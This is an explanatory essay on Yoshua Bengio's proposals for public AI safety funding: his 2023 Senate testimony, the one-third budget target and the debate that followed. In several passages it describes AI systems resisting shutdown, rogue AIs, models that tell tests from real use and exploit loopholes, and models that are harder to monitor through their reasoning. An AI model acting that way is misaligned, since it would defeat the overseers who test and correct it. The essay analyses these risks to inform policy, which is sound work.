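# Yoshua Bengio's call for public funding of AI safety research

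## What Bengio asked the US Senate for in 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that underlies today's leading AI systems. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They won it for making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, one of the largest academic institutes for deep learning. In 2023 he decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, which led him to found the nonprofit LawZero in 2025. He has also asked governments to fund AI safety research, and he made that request at length to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary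 Committee on 25 July 2023.

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to find, measure and limit the harm they can do. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. The two overlap, because a system that reliably does what people want is both safer and a better product.

Much of safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) explained the difficulty to the senators by comparing an AI system's goal to a contract. A company that hires a contractor cannot list every circumstance in the agreement, so the contractor can follow the agreement exactly and still not deliver what the company wanted. Mild failures of this kind were already familiar in 2023, such as chatbots that insulted their users and vision systems that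 recognised Black people's faces less well than other people's.

The severe case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This can happen even if nobody programs the system to want to survive. A system can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown, which leads to conflict when people try to shut it down. Lawmakers usually close loopholes after someone has exploited them. Bengio thought this was a poor plan for a very capable AI system, since the first exploited loophole might already do irreparable damage.

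### The written testimony

Bengio used to think human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away. After ChatGPT, he revised that to between a few years and a couple of decades. He told the senators that the short end of that range, about five years, worried him most, because scientists and regulators would probably need longer than that to prepare. This is an expert's forecast, and he gave it wide error bars. But the case for early funding only requires the short end to be likely enough that starting late would be too risky.

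He then named four conditions that together allow an AI system to cause major harm, each of them a point at which a government could step in:

- Access: who may use or modify powerful systems, and under what rules. Few people may fly a passenger jet, he noted, and someone vets those who do.
- Misalignment: how far a system's goals depart from what its operators and society intend.
- Raw intellectual power: what a system can understand and plan, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and training data.
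- Scope of actions: what the system can affect. One that controls weapons can do more damage than one that runs a building's heating.

Ordinary regulation can address three of these. A government can license users, track large computing clusters and restrict what a system connects to. Misalignment is harder to regulate because a law can require an aligned system, but nobody knew how to guarantee one, so the argument for regulation becomes an argument for research. The problem remained in 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that Bengio chairs and that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

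Bengio asked governments to do three things. The first was to regulate AI, with independent audits and criminal penalties for developing systems with dangerous capabilities. The second was to greatly speed up open research on AI safety and governance. The third was to invest immediately in countermeasures against "rogue AIs", by which he meant powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether a person set those goals or they arose by accident.

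Bengio's third request, for countermeasures, was meant to address the risk that would remain even with the regulation he requested first. Some countries will have weak rules, criminals will ignore the rules, and companies or armies in a race may skimp on safety. During questions at the hearing, Bengio estimated that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he did not explain how he reached that number.

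He wanted that work done in several highly secure laboratories, in different countries, under multilateral oversight. Neutral and autonomous bodies should lead them, "ideally non-profit and non-governmental", so that neither national nor commercial interests would steer the research. Outsiders could audit the labs against internationally agreed safety rules. Bengio expected a network whose members pursued independent ideas to be more efficient than a single centre, though a single centre would be simpler to run. A network spread over several countries could also survive the failure of one part.

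### How much money

In his written testimony, Bengio gave no sum or share of any budget. He instead drew comparisons with the space programme and nuclear technologies in one passage, and with space exploration and nuclear fusion in another. These convey ambition, but they are too different from each other to establish how much money to appropriate. Bengio also did not specify who would pay for the labs, though he asked governments in general terms for substantial additional resources.

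Bengio went further in his spoken testimony. In his opening statement, he asked for at least as much money for safeguards as the world was investing in making AI more capable, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He repeated the proportion near the end, when Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked each witness for one or two recommendations. The money could include incentives to companies as well as direct investment in nonprofits, so he was not asking the Treasury to match the industry alone. Equal funding would mean that half of all spending went to safeguards, while the request he and 24 co-authors published in *Science* in 2024 was for at least a third.

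Another witness, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups that aimed at human-level AI. He put this at about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, the agency that pays for much of America's basic research. On that estimate, the parity Bengio asked for would have required some $120 billion a year. Russell concluded that no government agency could match the industry's resources, and he proposed redirecting the companies' own money instead. He argued that companies would have a strong reason to pay for understanding their systems if regulators could force a misbehaving system off the market until its maker showed that the fault would not recur. The third witness, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, asked for public money mainly for the science of testing.

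The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, agreed with Bengio in principle. He opened the hearing by calling for an agency that would not only write rules but also be "investing proactively in research" on countermeasures. He returned to the idea midway through the session and again at the end. He said government had an obligation to invest in safety because it could not rely on private companies to police themselves, and he compared the work to the development of seat belts and air bags. He did not name a sum either. Hawley spent most of his time on corporate power, supply chains and the treatment of workers, and took no position on research funding.

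Blumenthal asked whether the regulator he hoped to create should be responsible for countermeasures. Bengio agreed that the investment was necessary, but he described a different kind of institution, nonprofit organisations shared with allied countries.

### Public money without public control

Nine days after the hearing, a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, met to discuss the future of AI. For that meeting, Bengio (2023) added in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* that governments would provide most of the labs' funding. The labs would operate much like academic ones, but with enough money to pool expensive computing and attract the necessary talent. They would also coordinate closely with the member countries' national security services, partly to understand the threats and partly because those services would help deploy any defence.

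Bengio made his fullest argument for the network's design in September, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), an article for the *Journal of Democracy*. He called the network a "Plan B" in case regulation failed, and held that even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe is unacceptable. This is a weak premise for a budget because it sets no limit on spending against this danger or any other. His reasons for the network's design are more useful, and they don't depend on the size of the grant.

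He conceded that a for-profit lab could probably raise money faster. But its investors would want a growing market share, which would discourage the lab from sharing discoveries and push it towards riskier products. For example, an AI system that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. At the hearing, he had said more bluntly that the aim of making money should not mix with the "single minded" aim of defending humanity.

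A government that pays for advanced AI may want to use it for military advantage, for economic advantage over other countries, or against political opponents at home. Bengio therefore wanted democracies to negotiate the funding jointly, with rules that forbade the labs to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set standards across the network and might pool computing power and part of the money. Several countries would take part so that no single one held the strongest systems. He had warned the senators at the hearing that a country that was democratic when it gained such power might not stay democratic. He suggested starting with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or with the G7 group of large advanced economies.

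The labs are supposed to be independent of governments, yet they would get most of their funding from those governments and work with their security services every day. Joint funding would help because no single funder could dictate terms. It would help less if the largest contributor decided to ignore the rules, and Bengio only outlined the governance needed to prevent that.

### Open research and secret research

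Bengio, who had long championed open publication, asked for a large programme of classified research on countermeasures, which labs would share only within the network. He argued that published defences would help criminals, or a rogue AI with internet access, design attacks that get around them. Research on how to make AI systems safe and how to govern them should be public, he said, and governments could expand it quickly by giving more money to academic labs. At the hearing he applied the same division to diplomacy, seeking agreement with China on safety rules, which every country needs to follow, and work with allies on countermeasures.

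The secret and open research would be hard to keep separate in practice. A defensive AI system also has to be aligned, or it becomes the threat it was meant to stop, so the secret labs would be working on the same central problem as the open ones. Bengio said the network should keep advances in capability to itself but share some other results. Safety methods should probably go to all countries, and useful by-products, in medicine for instance, to academia or industry. He did not say who would decide whether a result was a safety method or an advance in capability, and a single result can easily be both.

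Secrecy also reduces scrutiny. Bengio answered that the labs would share work with one another, and he pointed out that only a few labs had made the early advances in deep learning. That precedent is better evidence that a few labs can make progress than that they can do so in secret, because those labs published their results and anyone could check them.

A larger difficulty is that public money for countermeasures would pay for capabilities research at or beyond the state of the art. Bengio wanted the labs' defensive AI systems to be more intelligent than the rogue ones they might face, and he expected rogue systems to draw on the latest published research.

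### From research labs to frontier labs

On 6 December 2023, the Senate held a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In his submission, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) proposed several government-funded, nonprofit "Frontier AI labs" spread across liberal democracies. A frontier lab is usually a company that builds the most capable AI models. Bengio's labs would be public counterparts to these companies and would work on alignment and on defence against misused or runaway AI. They would cost more than grants to universities, since he had estimated in July that training one large model cost around a hundred million dollars.

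The statement makes a clearer case for having several labs than the July testimony did. If developers release the most capable systems for anyone to download, terrorists can get them too. If one closed system is far ahead of the others, an authoritarian takeover, a leak or a loss of control could leave everyone else defenceless. Several labs that share their progress with each other avoid both outcomes, since the rest can respond if one system goes wrong.

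But each additional lab is also another place where something can go wrong. The design works only if defence can keep pace with attack and if the remaining labs' systems are aligned, and Bengio said nobody could yet ensure alignment. He warned that, without further progress on control, the world must not start an AI race and so create the threat it hoped to prevent. To guard against abuse of the labs' power, he suggested a board that included civil society, independent academics and representatives of other countries.

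Bengio's second recommendation that day was public research money. His first was to require developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before full training and deployment, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. He expected this rule to also give companies a strong incentive to invest in alignment research themselves. Russell had told the senators something similar in July. The rule would bring in more private money than any public funder had offered.

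## The case for spending a third of AI research budgets on safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. They described this as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

The article has 25 authors, including three Turing Award winners, the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, and Stuart Russell, who had testified beside Bengio. It is a Policy Forum article, so it argues for a position and reports no experiment. The authors' standing is good evidence that serious researchers share the worry, but weaker evidence for spending any particular fraction of a budget on safety.

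A first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), had appeared seven months earlier. Insurance Journal (2023) reported its release on 24 October 2023, a week before the first AI Safety Summit.

### Why safety would need its own money

The authors began with the speed of progress. In 2019 GPT-2, an early language model, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later similar systems were writing software. The authors expected companies to be able to pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. Alphabet, Google's parent, held about $114 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022, while GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million, according to its chief executive. The authors thought AI might outperform people in many critical domains within the current decade or the next, and considered this likely enough to plan for.

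Bengio and his co-authors doubted that safety would improve automatically as AI advanced, so they thought it needed separate funding. Developers can make a system more capable by using more computing power, but a more capable system is also better at exploiting gaps in human supervision, for example by giving false but convincing answers. Robustness, or reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, improves in some respects as systems get larger and worsens in others.

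Most of the argument depends on this step, because if bigger models were simply safer, funders could leave safety to the companies. The step is more convincing for faults that no customer would notice, since a company has less reason to look for those than to fix a chatbot that insults its customers. Public money could add most in the search for such unnoticed faults.

The authors also argued that few people were working on these problems, and estimated that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. An extra grant tends to achieve more in a neglected field than in a crowded one, as long as researchers are ready to use it.

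Finally, they argued that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If the danger comes later than they fear, funders will have paid for some research before anyone needed it. If it comes when they expect and funders have waited, the damage may be irreversible. They warned that governments, which took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, might not have that long with AI. This argument is persuasive as long as early research stays useful. If future systems work quite differently from today's, some of the early money will be wasted and the risk will remain.

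The authors admitted that they did not know whether research could solve the problems in time, since some may require breakthroughs that nobody can plan. But they argued that more effort might still reduce the risk, because researchers had made comparatively little so far. If safety remained too difficult, they thought governments would need extreme measures to stop competing companies from cutting corners.

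### What the money would pay for

The *Science* article lists nine research areas. Five of them concern building safe systems in the first place:

- Oversight and honesty: supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.
- Robustness: making systems behave predictably in new situations and under attack.
- Interpretability: learning how a model reaches its decisions by studying its inner workings.
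- Inclusive development: reducing bias and taking in the values of the many populations that AI will affect.
- Emerging problems: preparing for failures that researchers have seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that interferes with its own shutdown mechanism.

The remaining four would help people govern AI or limit the damage when safety fails. Researchers would develop tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. They would develop separate tests of alignment, which are harder to design because a system may behave well only while someone is testing it. They would study how a system's risks depend on its social setting, including who uses it and for what. And they would work on resilience, meaning defences against cyberattacks, biological threats and influence operations that use AI.

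This list is broad enough that a funder could meet the target without paying for any research on alignment. A study of bias in hiring software qualifies, and so does a system that detects new pathogens.

Bengio and colleagues named three ways for governments to pay. A grant pays researchers in advance for proposed work, so the funder bears the loss if the work fails. A prize goes only to whoever achieves a stated result. Under an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product at an agreed price if someone succeeds in making it. Companies can then invest in developing it knowing that it will have a buyer.

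Prizes and purchase commitments both require a test of success that the funder can define in advance. That is feasible for a tool that detects a certain kind of cyberattack, but much less feasible for alignment. The authors themselves said in 2023 that nobody knew how to test the safety of advanced autonomous AI properly. Governments would therefore have to fund work on this central problem mostly through grants.

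### Where the third comes from

The only reason the authors gave for setting the share at one third was that it would be comparable to capabilities spending. They did not estimate what work in the nine areas would cost or how many researchers could make good use of the money, and they did not compare what the first tenth of a budget would buy with what the last tenth would.

The first version, from October 2023, supports this reading. In it, Bengio and colleagues also asked for one third, but they listed only five research areas and did not mention the 1–3% estimate, prizes or purchase commitments. By May they had added evidence and nearly doubled the list of things to pay for, but they still asked for one third. The fraction would probably have changed if they had calculated it from costs.

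Scientists from China and the West who had met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, proposed the same fraction that month. In their joint statement (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023), they asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". They did not explain how they arrived at that fraction either.

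Six of the 19 signatories, including Bengio and Russell, also co-wrote the preprint, so the two documents are not independent support for the one-third figure. The Ditchley wording is stricter for companies because it leaves out "ethical use". Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the *Science* article, later said in the University of Oxford's press release for it, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, that a third "should be the minimum".

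A round number is easy to remember. In principle it is also easy to check, but only if people agree on what to count.

A hypothetical public funder that spends 300 million a year on AI research would have to spend 100 million on safety to meet the target. If the other 200 million all went to capabilities, capabilities would get twice as much as safety, which is not "comparable" in any ordinary sense. The request is consistent only if about 100 million goes to neither, for instance to using existing AI in medicine or to shared computers. A third for safety would then equal the parity Bengio had asked for in the Senate. If every project were either safety or capabilities, parity would take 150 million.

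Now suppose that the funder already spends 100 million on capabilities and 100 million on medicine and computers. It divides the last 100 million among alignment and related work (30 million), bias and privacy (30 million), and the reliability of ordinary products such as software that reads X-rays (40 million). Its safety share depends on the definition:

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of 300 million |
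|---|---|---|
| Alignment and related work only | 30 million | 10% |
| Also bias and privacy | 60 million | 20% |
| Also the reliability of ordinary products | 100 million | 33% |

The funder can go from far below the target to exactly meeting it without changing any grants. It can also shrink the total. Reclassifying 60 million in computer spending as infrastructure would raise the safety share under the middle definition from 20% to 25%.

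Real research divides in much the same way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by the safety and ethics terms they used. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Counting ethics papers along with safety papers therefore roughly doubles the total. The *Science* target includes both fields, so a fair test of it has to count both.

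### How much AI research concerns safety

The estimate of 1–3% rests on two counts of publications. The first is from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). Ashwin Acharya also co-wrote the 25-author paper in *Science*. Toner and Acharya used a map that groups papers by their citations to one another. They searched it by keyword for groups on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which is research on having a machine infer what people want. The search produced 42 groups, which they cut to eight after reading titles and abstracts. Those eight contained 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million in groups that were mostly about AI. They concluded that safety might be "less than 1 percent" of AI research.

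They called the result exploratory, and it could be too high or too low. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a system, such as a stop sign with stickers that a car misreads. Many of the papers on reward learning were about teaching robots by demonstration and had little to do with safety. On the other hand, the count left out relevant papers in other groups and whole areas of safety research outside the three.

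The second count is from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project that tracks research with a large database of scholarly articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of AI research. ETO explained that it had to write its own definition because the field has no authoritative journal and no accepted standard for what belongs in it. It chose a very broad definition and trained a model to find articles that fit. The two published figures are just under 1% and about 2%, and the upper end of the 1–3% range presumably allows for error.

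The share has probably risen since. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a 2025 update, still put it at about 2%, with some 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. ETO's newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, imply roughly 3%. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 safety articles in all. Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles, which ETO gives as 25% of the total, so there were about 1.84 million AI articles. Part of the apparent rise may come from a change in how ETO classifies research fields, which it noted in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

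The share is higher at the leading conferences. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Together, the two made up less than 13% of papers in 2025. Silva and Oduro counted work on the reliability of ordinary AI systems separately, so the widest definition of safety, which includes that work, would give a higher share.

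They also found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. A funder that spent its third on safety in the narrow sense would therefore fund little research on existing harms, which Bengio and colleagues also wanted studied.

None of these figures measures money. A paper that took one student a summer counts the same as one that required a training run costing millions. ETO's counts also leave out unpublished work, and companies have commercial reasons to keep much of their research private. Since capabilities research at frontier labs uses enormous amounts of computing power, safety's share of spending is probably lower than its share of papers. But that is a guess, and the 1–3% figure doesn't show how far any particular funder is from spending a third on safety.

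### What governments spend now

The clearest example is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds research on making them safer. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26. In October 2025 the science ministry planned to give it £60 million a year for the following four years, or £240 million in total, which the ministry described as enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025).

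UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, says it will spend £1.6 billion directly on AI over the same four years. If all of the institute's money counts as safety research and none of UKRI's does, safety gets about 13% of the combined £1.84 billion. The government would have to spend £800 million on safety, alongside UKRI's £1.6 billion, to bring it to a third of the total.

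The 13% is only a rough guide. UKRI lists explainable and trustworthy AI among its interests, and counting any money for those would raise the share, while counting the AI spending elsewhere in UKRI's budget would lower it. The institute's £240 million is a similar share, 12%, of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

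The gap would also widen under the plans. UKRI's budget for AI research under the government's priorities rises from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*. With the institute's budget flat, UKRI would budget £2.40 for this research for each pound the institute gets in 2026–27, and £6.60 in 2029–30.

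In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spends all of it within the same four years, the 13% rises to 18%.

That money is part of a larger package of around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The largest part funds biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. The *Science* list puts such defences under "resilience". If the entire package counted as safety research and fell within the four years, Britain's share would be about 34%, just over the target. If biosecurity work like this doesn't count as AI safety research, Britain is far short of a third.

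Much less money goes to alignment. The institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15.9 million, or C$29 million, about a quarter of what the institute spends in a year. Some of that money is private. The Government of Canada (2025) listed Amazon's cloud business, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency among the backers. The project offers grants of up to C$1.8 million, access to computers, and venture capital for companies that work on alignment. Bengio sits on its advisory board.

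Canada contributed C$1 million to the project through its own AI Safety Institute, which it set up in November 2024. The Canadian institute supports research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council, which runs projects that the government chooses. Canada later made a far larger commitment to LawZero, jointly with Germany.

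The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to the University of Oxford, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that Congress give the centre at least $84 million a year, about eight times its 2024 budget. That would roughly match what Britain had planned for its own institute before the October increase.

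## Objections to the target and to public leadership

The Institute for Progress proposed $84 million a year for America's testing centre, which is less than Bengio's 2023 estimate of the cost of training one large model. A public institute with that budget can't build the systems it is supposed to make safe. Frontier labs can, and they employ many of the people who understand those systems best, so perhaps they should lead the research.

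### Safety research inside the companies

Dario Amodei, who testified beside Bengio in 2023, helped found Anthropic on the idea that a careful developer can reduce the danger from everyone's models, because AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a leading lab publishes safety methods that rivals can adopt. Its good practices also attract staff, and rivals copy them to compete for the same people. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. A public institute can publish methods too, but it has less power to make a company worry about losing recruits.

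Some problems are also hard to see from outside an AI company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told OpenAI's oversight bodies that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". All three had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them. Korbak had helped investigate why some newer OpenAI models had become harder to monitor through the reasoning they write out before answering. An outsider would have needed access to the models, and probably to their training records, to do the same work.

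The companies also have far more computing power than public institutes, and they keep much of what they learn to themselves. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share data on how much their models have improved at the first stage of training. Even if a government bought a public lab equally good computers, the lab would start behind because it couldn't buy the methods that companies keep secret. Even Anthropic once needed help with hardware, and Amodei told the senators in 2023 that its relationship with Google, an early investor, was mainly about hardware, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

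Supporters of public research can accept all of this and still distrust the companies' incentives. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI used about 12%.

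A third would be more than five times the safety figure. The comparison is rough, because one week may not be typical and computing power is only part of a budget. Safety research that relies mostly on people's time would take a larger share of the budget than of the computing power. Still, Anthropic's founders wanted to lead on safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company adds that it would expect its numbers to shift if the labs coordinated on slowing down, which suggests that competition affects how it uses its computing power.

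Amodei does not ask the public to rely on companies alone. He warns that one company's defection could endanger everyone even if all the others behaved well, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He wants a law that would do five things:

- require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally;
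- require government agencies or licensed outsiders to test frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones;
- give outside evaluators inside each company roughly the access that employees have;
- prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement;
- moderate the pace at which capabilities advance across the industry.

None of the five is a research budget, but government testing would need staff, computers and reliable tests. In 2023 Amodei told the senators that the science of testing was "in its infancy". He said developers could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, and that wide release created the risk. To address this, he asked Congress to fund NIST, the US standards agency, and the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. Amodei and Bengio therefore agree that governments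 should pay for some safety research. They disagree more about whether a company that sells advanced AI is the best place to make it safe.

### How independent outsiders can be

Anthropic has already taken some of these steps voluntarily. Amodei wrote in the same essay that the company waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These delays show that a frontier lab will sometimes accept a commercial cost, but the company can drop them because they are voluntary.

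The same weakness affects evaluators who work inside a company by invitation. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that supervisors have power over banks because governments require their presence and can impose severe fines. Without that backing, he argues, monitoring "gets captured by industry". He adds that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, while evaluators who earn the same will depend on the industry's backers for their salaries.

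An assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows both the value and the limits of voluntary access. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is important public information that nobody could have produced from published material.

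METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company didn't want its confidential information to speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable and has a safety case, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check most of the basis for it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where it had relied on hidden evidence. It takes donations and refuses payment from the companies, although it accepts free use of their models. It therefore depends mainly on access, which a company can withdraw, rather than on money.

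Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe how quickly cooperation can weaken. They write that their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that OpenAI had previously encouraged. Their account is disputed, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. But whoever is right about the dismissals, outside research that depends on a company's customs can end when those customs change.

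Governments could fix this without training their own frontier model. They could require companies to give qualified researchers access to models, pay those researchers from public funds, and provide secure computers for experiments. Public researchers can also study models that developers release for anyone to download. Companies would keep their lead in building AI but could no longer choose who examines it. This would be cheaper than the network of public labs Bengio proposed, though it would do less to create an independent defence in case a company lost control of its system.

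### Counting money or counting results

A budget share measures only spending, and a funder can spend a great deal without making anything safer. Safety work can also make AI more capable. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) examined part of this problem in *Safetywashing*. For each of dozens of language models, they combined the scores on ordinary ability tests into one capabilities score, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests correlated with it.

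Models' scores on many safety tests closely tracked their general capability. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. A developer could therefore improve its score by building a more capable model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". Other tests did not show this pattern. For example, more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

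The study is better evidence against certain tests than against safety research. A correlation across models can't show whether a particular safety technique made any of them more capable, but it does show that a funder who pays for higher scores on the wrong test may fund progress that would have happened anyway.

The way companies train models makes it harder to separate safety research from work on capabilities. Kaplan explains that developers first train a model on text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. The second stage teaches the model to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless, so a better method could improve all of these at once. Stuart Russell told the senators that there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", since AI that harms people is not good AI. Where that is true, companies have a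 good reason to fund safety research themselves, and public money adds less.

People who want to limit capabilities research face the same problem of definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, conclude that the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify research perfectly. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape a limit, so they would rather count some harmless research as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as something else. A public funder could apply the same rule to the one-third target, so that fewer grants would count as safety research but the total would be harder to inflate.

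A share can also rise because the rest of the budget shrinks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then move computing power away from capabilities research. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Other research would then rise from about 6% of all research computing to 37%, passing one third even though most of the freed computing power went to serving customers. If capabilities research had stayed at 64%, other research would have needed 32% of the company's computing power to reach one third of research computing.

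One alternative is to set a target for results. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which each lab would stop at an agreed level of capability until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue. This would reward labs for methods that work, regardless of how much they spend on them. It would also require a trustworthy measure of understanding, which brings back the problem that Ren and colleagues found.

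Until such measures exist, a spending target has the practical advantage that a government can promise money but not a scientific discovery. The target works best if funders also ask whether a company would have paid for a project anyway. Companies have little commercial reason to fund independent checks of their own claims, or methods that make a system safer but slower.

### Other ways to reduce the harm

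Some researchers would spend the money elsewhere even if funders could measure safety well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but they regard alignment as only one of many defences. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Alignment research protects people only from systems whose developers use it, whereas securing a hospital's computers, for example, makes the hospital safer whichever model an attacker has.

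They also think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For instance, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years. They therefore want to reform institutions as well as protect them. Funding these reforms could be useful even if nobody loses control of an AI system, which is an advantage over research that matters only in a catastrophe.

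But slow institutions are also a reason for urgency, because organisations that take years to adopt AI may also take years to build defences against it. How much time they have is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents, and they conclude that the agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed on well-specified tasks, so both results can be right. The faster trend matters most if well-specified tasks make up much of the work of building the next model.

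A funder could follow Kapoor and colleagues' priorities and still meet the one-third target, because the *Science* paper counts both resilience and bias as safety and ethical use. The dispute is then about how to divide that third. In Britain, resilience is already better funded by one measure, since two biosecurity projects in the 2026 security package will get about ten times the Alignment Project's initial funding. But resilience cannot entirely replace alignment. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI, and defenders will need their own AI systems to do what they intend.

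Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, disputes the premise that humans could lose control of AI. In a 2024 interview with *Time*, he called it a fallacy that an intelligent system will want to take over, and argued that the smartest people are not the ones who try to dominate others. He expected smarter, well-behaved systems to defeat any badly behaved ones, much as police deal with criminals. On this view, governments should spend very little on preventing loss of control, though they might still fund work on bias or misuse.

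LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are different things, but Bengio's argument about shutdown applies to a system with almost any goal, even if that goal has nothing to do with seeking power. LeCun's solution also assumes much of what safety research is trying to provide, since somebody has to make the police systems reliable and keep them ahead of the systems they police. That work is close to the research on countermeasures that Bengio asked the Senate to fund.

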